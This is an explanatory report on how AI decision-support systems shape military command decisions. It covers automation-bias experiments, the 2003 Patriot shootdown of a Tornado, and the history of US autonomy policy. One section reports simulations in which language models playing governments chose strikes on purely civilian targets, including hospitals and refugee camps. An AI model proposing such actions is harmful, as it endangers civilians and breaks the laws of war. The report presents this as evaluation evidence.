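# Human judgement in AI-assisted military command: what national defence policies say and leave out

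## What does it mean for AI to support a command decision?

Military commanders decide where forces go, what they attack and when they hold back, and they have always relied on other people to gather and condense the information. A decision-support system is software that does part of that work by giving a human analyses, predictions or recommendations, while leaving the decision to them. Armed forces now use AI in this role to sort intelligence, nominate targets and propose plans, and nearly every defence ministry with a published policy on this use holds that a human remains responsible for the result. The strength of that assurance depends on what the human can see and understand, and on whether they can refuse the system's recommendations.

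AI can support many military decisions besides targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), includes decisions about whom to detain and for how long. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), Probasco, Burtell and colleagues reviewed mostly American products and proposals and found uses in planning resupply, responding to mass casualties, pairing weapons with targets and forecasting who would win a fight. Some products do one narrow job, while others span many. The US military, for example, is adopting the Maven Smart System to connect operators with sensor feeds, platforms and algorithms (JURIST, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, 2026).

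Computer aids of this sort are decades old. A traditional one follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning system instead derives its rules from labelled examples. It classifies an object as a missile based on how closely the object resembles those labelled "missile" in its training data. Its answer is probabilistic, and the user often can't trace how the system reached it.

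### One decision, from sensor to order

Suppose a brigade holds a river line. Its commander, a colonel, hears that enemy armour may be massing in a wood near a village on the far bank, and she has to decide whether to strike.

Drones, a satellite and a radio-intercept unit collect far more data than the colonel's analysts can look at. AI may already be used at this stage, to pick which stretches of video an analyst watches. The colonel does not see this selection, so she does not know what was left out.

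The next step is classification. An image model draws boxes around twelve shapes under the trees and labels each one "tank, 85%". Twelve red icons then appear on the colonel's map, without the percentages. If 85 of every 100 such labels prove correct, she should expect about two of the twelve icons to be something other than tanks. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all twelve are tanks is 0.85 to the twelfth power, or about 14%.

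The next step is target nomination. The software combines the labels with the radio intercepts and ranks the wood first on a list, above a fuel depot and a bridge. A human could reorder the list, but the ranking has already steered attention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) make the same point about prioritisation software generally, that it influences which potential targets the user sees and dwells on.

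The staff then prepare courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander, perhaps using a language model to draft them. The brigade can shell the wood now, send a drone for a closer look, or wait until the vehicles move away from the village. Each option comes with estimates of ammunition, time and enemy losses. If the software ranked a fourth option too low to display, the colonel will not know it existed.

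A legal adviser applies international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and obliges an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Software may supply the blast estimate or the number of people thought to be in the village. A human has to make the judgement, in the ICRC's view, and a commander who relies solely on one system's output to judge a target lawful has probably not met her obligation to weigh the information available from all sources.

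Finally the colonel approves, and a fire order goes to the artillery. Software may then estimate the damage, and the estimate feeds the next target list. In this example she had several chances to ask a question, but in a more integrated system she might have only one. The ICRC's example of the output that militaries hope for is an 85% confidence prediction that a vehicle is a threatening enemy tank, with a long-range artillery strike as the best response. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report that the ICRC commissioned, warns that a system which merges many steps into a single output can reduce the human role to approving or rejecting a finished plan. An early error also gets harder to spot with each step, because twelve doubtful shapes look like established fact once they have become a ranked target with an ammunition estimate attached.

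### From the river line to the cabinet room

The colonel's decision is tactical because it concerns a single engagement. Operational decisions, such as which crossings to hold this month and with what reserves, join engagements into a campaign. Strategic decisions match military means to the aims of the war as a whole. At the political level, above these three, heads of government, ministers and legislatures choose the aims and limits of a war and decide whether to begin armed action at all (the decision on resort to force).

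The borders between the strategic, operational and tactical levels are loose. For instance, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, place target nomination at the operational level, though the strike that follows may be small. They found that most uses reported as of September 2024 were operational or tactical, and that there were few details about strategic uses such as early warning and war games. A year later, Blanchard and Bruun judged that AI support for setting the overall goals of a targeting effort was probably still more aspiration than fact, although war games run with AI might shape those goals indirectly.

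That evidence is thin, perhaps partly because of secrecy. Some of the products on offer are suited to decisions made above the rank of colonel. The list that Probasco and colleagues compiled includes early warning of preparations for war and forecasts of political instability, which would naturally go to a minister. The ICRC notes that haste matters at this level too, because states may avoid or escalate a conflict depending on how people respond to a machine's analysis.

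### Where support shades into autonomy

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and prioritise possible targets for the operator. Other governments and writers define these terms differently, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the lack of any agreed definition.

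As worded, the American directive covers weapons and their built-in software, but not systems that aren't weapon systems. The same target-cueing program could therefore be covered when it is part of a missile battery but not when it runs on a planning computer in a headquarters.

For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a human believes the output and acts on it. This human step is a safeguard only if the person might act differently.

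Often the equipment alone doesn't determine whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. A decision-support system can drift towards the second mode without anyone changing a setting. Blanchard and Bruun argue that if recommendations come fast and the operator passively approves them, the software has become a de facto autonomous weapon. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, likewise doubts that the mere presence of an authorising human is the central safeguard. The colonel's approval is more than a formality only if she could have reached a different answer with the time and information she had.

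Policy debates use several easily confused terms for the human's role. A human in the loop must act or approve before anything happens, while a human on the loop monitors the machine as it acts and can stop it. Decision support, by definition, keeps a human in the loop. On-the-loop control exists largely because some threats, such as a salvo of incoming missiles, leave no time for approval. The US directive exempts certain supervised defensive systems of this kind from its special senior review. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) objects that both terms describe the human's position in the process but not whether that person has any effect on the outcome.

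Two further terms are meant to set a standard for the human's contribution. The American term is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force, but it sets no minimum level of involvement. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, calls the standard flexible and takes it to mean in practice that people can understand, intervene in and override the system, which is more specific than the phrase itself.

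Campaigners and some states seek a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which a human must understand and direct each use of force. Governments still disagree about how strict the requirement should be. At UN talks in September 2026, American and Russian delegates secured the removal of a draft requirement that a human verify any target identified by AI before a strike, according to a Washington Post account relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

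### Three sources of failure

Suppose the brigade shells the wood and kills farm workers. The cause could be the machine, the colonel's interpretation of its output, or her headquarters.

The machine may have been wrong because the shapes were harvesters or enemy decoys. Image models are most likely to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings from pictures of Houston and might not perform well in Germany or Russia. The problem is worse in war because there is little data to train on and the enemy has every reason to look unfamiliar. Other questions have no answer that a machine could reliably find. You can learn from a thousand tosses that a coin is fair, but you still can't predict the next toss, and predicting where the enemy will move is somewhat similar. Testing and limits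 on where a force may use the system can reduce model errors. Where the uncertainty is irreducible, the remedy is to stop expecting a certain answer.

In the second case the output was reasonable and the human misjudged it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would lead the colonel to take twelve icons for twelve tanks. Bode describes it as one of the best-documented biases and notes that it grows under pressure and stress. The ICRC adds that people are especially likely to over-rely on an output that fits what they already expected. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. After two false alarms in the morning, the colonel might dismiss a correct warning that the vehicles were harvesters. Training and clearer displays are the usual answers, and they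 have to address both biases. A course that only teaches officers to distrust the machine would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

The third source is organisational. The colonel or her legal adviser doubts the label but cannot act on that doubt, because the headquarters expects an answer in ninety seconds or because only a higher command may halt the strike. Speed is a large part of why armed forces want these systems. Holland Michel cites estimates that target searches could take minutes instead of hours, and that processes that took minutes could take seconds. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns of hasty or under-resourced decisions by organisations that overrate what the AI can do. The advocacy group ARI goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), contending that realistic combat conditions routinely turn on-the-loop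 supervision into rubber-stamping. That is more a prediction than a measurement, though Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) points to accounts of Israeli personnel who appeared to approve targets within seconds. Fixing this would take a rule that gives someone the time to check and the authority to stop the strike, which software testing cannot provide.

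Real incidents will mix all three, and an investigator may struggle to separate them. The US directive defines "failure" broadly enough to include human error and faulty human-machine interaction, as well as software faults, jamming and decoys. Its list of examples is open-ended but does not mention a shortage of time or of authority to object.

### How far each kind of text binds

A promise of human judgement means something different in a law than in a brochure. Constitutions vary by country, but the main kinds of document work roughly as follows.

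| Text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Binds the government and its forces; only the legislature can change it, though courts are often reluctant to hear military cases |
| Directive | Defence minister or deputy | Binds everyone in the ministry and forces; the ministry can rewrite it, and sometimes waive it |
| Doctrine | Military headquarters | Guides how the force fights; commanders may depart from it with good reason |
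| Strategy | Government or ministry | Sets aims and priorities; seldom tells a commander what to do in a given case |
| Statement of principles | Ministry, or several states together | Commits its authors politically; has little force inside a headquarters until an order or contract takes it up |

International humanitarian law binds states and individual commanders whatever a ministry has or hasn't published.

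The American directive applies to every organisation within the Department of Defense, but it lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Changing it does not require a vote of Congress. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 calling for an update, and officials were still revising it after the September talks, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*.

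Principles can gain force when a more authoritative document adopts them. The Department of Defense announced its AI ethical principles in a 2020 memorandum, and the 2023 directive then required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. Without such a step, their standing is less certain. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated six tenets of "responsible AI", the label that defence ministries give to their principles and procedures for lawful, reliable and accountable AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the subject for Congress's audit office, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction".

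## How well do people judge when a machine advises them?

The colonel's approval is a safeguard only if she can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Much of the older research on that ability concerns pilots and hospital doctors, and experiments with military tasks are few and recent.

### Ten aircraft, nine countries

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

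Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from a few features, such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten test pictures, five easier and five harder, with some features hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

After each answer, a "team member" usually suggested an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine there was no advice, and the first answer stood. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right.

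Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with an index that combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. Under this interpretation, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to check it.

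The curve fits that account but doesn't establish it. The advice was right about half the time, so switching wasn't always a mistake. The most knowledgeable people also switched less than the least knowledgeable, so the switching rate alone can't show that the most knowledgeable were well calibrated and the least knowledgeable were averse to the advice. A separate analysis of people who had done badly during practice gives better support. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents got full marks on the two AI quiz questions.

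Other factors had modest effects. People switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when the pictures were harder, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as "extensively tested". Self-confidence had a somewhat larger effect. People who failed every practice picture changed over 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

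### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups saw the same kinds of aircraft and advice.

The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did in both sets of reported figures. The summary tables list rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while the text lists 6.5% and 11.6%, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

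Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the picture against the guide. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong-advice trials alone, a statistical model predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. On both measures, cadets were about half as prone to automation bias as the public.

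The cadets did no better than the public on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct advice from a machine. They rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If that is right, whatever made the cadets warier of bad advice did not help them accept good advice.

The 44% aversion figure may be too high, however. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44% of them with an AI adviser, would produce about 519 trials, and the analysis has 516, so almost none appear to have been excluded. If trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed stayed in, the figure counts people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch, and it greatly overstates aversion. The automation-bias result is more reliable, since cadets can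 switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice only when the AI disagreed with their first answer.

Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in several other ways. They identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. More of them studied science or engineering, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The public had also answered in 2022, before chatbots became commonplace. The researchers argue that the difference in timing matters little because recognising an aircraft's outline takes no knowledge of technology.

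The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. This suggests that something about West Point explains the advantage, though it could be the academy's admissions rather than its training. In the same analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI solves the problem. An experiment that randomly assigned cadets to a course and tested them afterwards would give stronger evidence of whether training helps than this comparison does.

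### The errors a commander would have to catch

Language models that draft courses of action can make errors that are less clear-cut than mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. Drinkall (2025) tried to measure some of these errors in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, running 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per country from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Dual-use sites, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians.

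All three models sometimes chose to strike purely civilian targets, a category that included hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini-2.5 did so at least once in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the last five.

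These errors were a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three, averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run out of a possible 252 actions, or about 1.4%. A reviewer would have to notice a few unlawful proposals among many acceptable ones. Dual-use strikes were far more common, at roughly 15 to 17 per run for every model, and they are harder to review because their lawfulness depends on facts about the site and the military gain.

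The percentages are weak evidence of how often a fielded system would err. Half of the actions the models could choose were strikes, which may have nudged them towards violence, and no humans played the same crises for comparison. The models played governments, whereas a staff tool would advise an officer. All three models are now old, and none had special training for military use.

Recalling the rules does not seem to be the main difficulty for models. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from about 81% to about 95%. GPT-4o was among the best, yet it chose civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's runs. A question that sets out the facts and offers three answers is much easier than a crisis in which the model must identify, unprompted, that a legal rule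 applies.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that harder test by using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models suited to field equipment broke it in up to about 70% of cases. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers withheld information. A headquarters that loses its link to a large data centre might have to rely on one of these small models while its own information about the battle is also poor.

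### The Tornado over Kuwait

On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when an American Patriot missile battery mistook it for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry.

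The battery's computer compared each track with programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began to descend, and a symbol on the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

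The crew then had the system send an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about nearby aircraft.

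The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, following their rules of engagement. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This was a human-in-the-loop decision, and the crew failed to stop the error. Automation bias only partly explains why. The crew accepted a wrong output, but their army had taught them to accept what the system reported, and they lacked the information that might have contradicted it. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including aircraft routing and the instructions to aircrew, and did not single out the crew's judgement as the cause.

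The American review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reached a similar view of the system as a whole. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, by contrast, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very small error rate could lead to deaths, and a second Patriot incident killed an American pilot. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

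Patriot officers had also concentrated so heavily on ballistic missiles during twelve years of preparation that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### What an approval rule leaves open

How well people review a machine's advice matters more than whether they review it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and each needs human approval. The reviewers are cautious and wrongly refuse 10% of the right nominations, so they approve 810 of them. The share of approved targets that are wrong then depends on how many of the 100 wrong nominations the reviewers catch.

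| Wrong nominations caught | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |
| 20 of 100 | 810 | 80 | 9.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 810 | 90 | 10.0% |

A human approves every target in every row, so all three headquarters comply with a rule that requires human approval. In the last row, the reviewers refuse right and wrong nominations at the same rate, so their approved list has the same proportion of wrong targets as the machine's. Refusing some recommendations therefore does not prove good judgement, since a reviewer could get the same result by refusing at random.

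The proportion of wrong nominations matters too. If only 500 of the 1,000 were right and the better reviewers still caught 70% of the errors, they would approve 450 right targets and 150 wrong ones, so a quarter of their approvals would be wrong. The same catch rate can therefore be tolerable when the enemy is obvious but disastrous when targets are among civilians or friendly aircraft.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, and that more human control can even make things worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches closely and remains responsible. This rule makes sense because the Navy knows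 far more about how its computer performs at that one repetitive task than anyone can know about how a model will perform when nominating targets in a new war.

### Do the remedies work?

Training is the remedy that armed forces turn to first, and the evidence for it is encouraging but indirect. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit. The nine-country survey gives reason to be wary of short courses, because the people most willing to switch had a middling background in AI. But it compared different people at one moment rather than following anyone through a course, so it can't show that a little teaching does harm. The Patriot case is a reminder that the content of training matters as much as the amount, since the inquiry called the crew fully trained.

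Explanations of a machine's reasoning seem to help most when they make users engage critically and check the output independently. The evidence for this is second-hand, from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that the colonel can test, such as the drone image behind a label, ought to be more useful than a fluent paragraph she can only believe or disbelieve.

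Cadets responded to statements about reliability, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The matched public barely distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. But the experimenters randomised whether the advice was right under both descriptions, so the "tested" adviser deserved no more trust than the other. The result shows that cadets heed a label, which is useful only when the label is true. The labels were verbal, and neither experiment tested a numerical score like the "85%" on the colonel's tank.

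People can become worse at catching a machine's errors as it becomes more accurate. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the invented example, suppose an upgrade raises the number of right nominations from 900 to 950, and the reviewers relax and catch 20% of the errors instead of 70%. They now approve 855 right targets and 40 wrong ones. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 3.6% to 4.5%, even though the machine makes half as many mistakes.

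The evidence for giving people more time is weaker than one might expect. Horowitz and Kahn found more switching in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. In Kuwait, a delay would probably have saved the Tornado because new information would have arrived. More time to study the same symbol might have changed nothing. Waiting is also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile could have hit the battery while its crew deliberated.

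Neither experiment tested a second reviewer. If two reviewers judge independently, each catches 70% of the errors, and both must approve a target, 9 wrong targets get through instead of 30, and the share of approved targets that are wrong falls to about 1.2%. They also approve fewer right targets, 729 instead of 810. If the second reviewer simply endorses the first's decisions, the results don't improve. Such deference is plausible because Horowitz and Kahn's participants were most willing to switch for a human analyst with extensive testing and training. Even people with perfect practice scores switched about 24% of the time on that analyst's advice.

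A second reviewer who looks at the same screen is likely to make the same mistake. The British inquiry thought that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had understood the wider air picture. That suggests giving the second reviewer a different source of information. In the colonel's case, the reviewer might be someone who can phone the village.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

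Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ much from anyone else. That defence is fair for the analyst who checks the boxes around twelve shapes, but weaker for the colonel, who has to weigh an uncertain label against civilian lives and the rest of the battle without a known correct answer to check against.

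The experiment may also overstate how well people judge in practice, because every participant committed to an answer before hearing the machine's. This is a form of the independent checking that Romeo and Conti recommend. A commander usually sees the recommendation first, with the red icons already on her map before she has formed any view of the wood.

Both studies cover only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The colonel would make an error of omission if the software missed a column of tanks and she therefore never asked about it. Reviewing nominations would not catch this error, because the tanks were never nominated.

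A survey that takes a few minutes also doesn't reproduce the experience of working for months with a system that is nearly always right. Participants faced no enemy and had no superior waiting for an answer, and cadets have not yet commanded anyone in war. Fear might make officers more careful than survey respondents, or fatigue might make them less careful, and we can't tell from these results which is the case.

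Kahn and colleagues also point out that some failures that look like automation bias come from the organisation. If standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a soldier who follows them is not showing a personal bias, and training in critical thinking will not fix the procedures. The researchers suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory, and repeating the aircraft test with sergeants, members of other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

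## What does the United States require of its commanders, and how has that changed?

If a bad procedure can make a careful soldier trust a machine too much, procedures deserve as much scrutiny as people. American defence officials wrote their first rules on autonomous weapons in 2012 and have since added principles, strategies and doctrine. The strictest rules still apply only to weapons. The software that put red icons on the colonel's map would fall mostly under less strict documents, and those issued in 2026 are largely about adopting AI faster.

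| Date | Text | Issued by | Force | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Deputy defense secretary | Directive | No |
| February 2020 | AI ethical principles | Defense secretary | Principles in a memorandum | Yes |
| 2021 | Six responsible AI tenets | Deputy defense secretary | Memorandum | Yes |
| 2022 | Responsible AI implementation pathway | Pentagon working council | Strategy | Yes |
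| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, revised | Deputy defense secretary | Directive | No, by express exclusion |
| January 2026 | "AI-first" strategy | Defense secretary | Memorandum with orders and deadlines | Yes, and promotes it |
| April 2026 | Joint targeting doctrine | Joint Staff | Doctrine | Yes, for targeting |
| June 2026 | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | President | Order to agencies | Yes |

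### A standard for designers

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from the Department of Defense's 2012 directive and is still in force. It requires engineers to design systems that allow officers to exercise judgment, so an officer who never does so has not violated it.

A US government white paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment also does not have to mean manual control. Suppose the colonel is American and launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its software finds a target and then dives on it. She chooses the search area, the half-hour and the type of vehicle, but the drone selects the particular vehicle, which she never sees. The weapon could meet the American standard if reviewers accept that her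 choices were enough judgment, but it would probably fail a test of meaningful human control.

Because the phrase has no fixed meaning, a lot depends on who reviews the weapon. The 2012 version required two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempted semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempted supervised systems that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not target people, and systems that used non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

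The directive's requirements for commanders themselves are brief. The combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must use these weapons as the designers, testers and trainers intended. They must take "appropriate care", obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, and get approval before using a weapon in a way that requires senior review. They are the highest operational decision-makers the directive covers. The directive sets no minimum time for checking a target and requires no second source of information.

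Its remedies for machine error are realistic testing, retesting after changes, and a design that breaks off an engagement or asks the operator for input when the engagement goes beyond what the commander intended. It lists "human error" but no particular bias, and its remedies for human error are training and an interface that operators can readily understand. Those remedies would not have been enough in Kuwait in 2003, when the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen was easy to understand but wrong.

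### Principles for every kind of AI

In 2020 the defense secretary adopted five principles requiring the Defense Department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to all of the department's AI, including commanders' planning software as well as their weapons. The first principle requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for what.

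Some of the principles suit decision support better than others. A "reliable" system must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. This is hard to achieve with a language model that a staff officer can ask anything. "Governable" includes the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. Switching off a planning tool is easy, but doing so does not withdraw a plan that the staff have already adopted.

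The "Equitable" principle requires the department to minimise unintended bias in its AI. This is the only bias the principles name; they do not mention people's tendencies to trust that AI too much or too little.

The six tenets of 2021 concern the institution more than the individual commander. They cover governance, troops' trust in the technology, the product life cycle, the setting of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. The 2022 pathway turned them into tasks for particular offices, though Congress's auditors later found that the department did not always follow its own guidelines. Some of the hardest work was still undone in January 2023, when the revised directive ordered officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles and the pathway. Without such requirements, the principles give a commander little help in deciding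 whether to trust what a system displays.

### What the 2023 revision changed

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, called the revision the first major policy update since 2012. But one official told reporters that it was "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the nine-country aircraft survey and then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said in Breaking Defense that the timing came from a rule requiring the department to revisit its directives every ten years. He also said that the directive prohibits no particular weapon.

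The sentence on human judgment survived almost word for word. The surrounding text changed more.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Person in the definitions | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Target selection | "Determination" that a target is to be engaged | "Identification" of a target for engagement |
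| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Defensive exemption | Crewed bases and platforms | Also some remote defences and uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Senior military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Urgent waiver of the review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

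Several of these changes matter less than they seem to. Dropping "human" before "operator" doesn't allow a machine to be the operator, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. A drone designed to find and attack targets on its own when the enemy jams its communications link would need senior review under either version. The only extra requirement in the 2012 wording was that designers prevent a semi-autonomous drone from doing this unintentionally. The waiver now extends to the legal check within the senior review, but it does not mention each armed service's separate duty to review the legality of its weapons.

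The new wording on testing is more accurate, because no test can ensure how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy. It also means someone must decide how much confidence is sufficient. Similarly, a new line in the definition of "failure" describes minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but no figure defines what is acceptable.

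The change to "target selection" could matter more for AI. Determining that a target is to be engaged is a decision, whereas identifying a target is closer to what an image model does. The newer wording therefore makes it easier to argue that software which identifies a target has already selected it. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still depends on the operator keeping control over "the decision to select", so the text also supports the opposite argument.

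The revision also requires reviewers to verify seven points before development instead of five, including how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets triggers a new review. Designers must use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and data and surroundings must be monitored for changes that could cause failures.

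Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Klare argued in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that the revision seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. The wider defensive exemption supports that view, but the added checks count against it.

### Why the colonel's software escapes the review

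The directive has excluded systems that aren't weapons since 2012, at first implicitly and since 2023 explicitly. The colonel's planning software therefore needs no senior review, even if its rankings lead to far more strikes than any single autonomous weapon would carry out.

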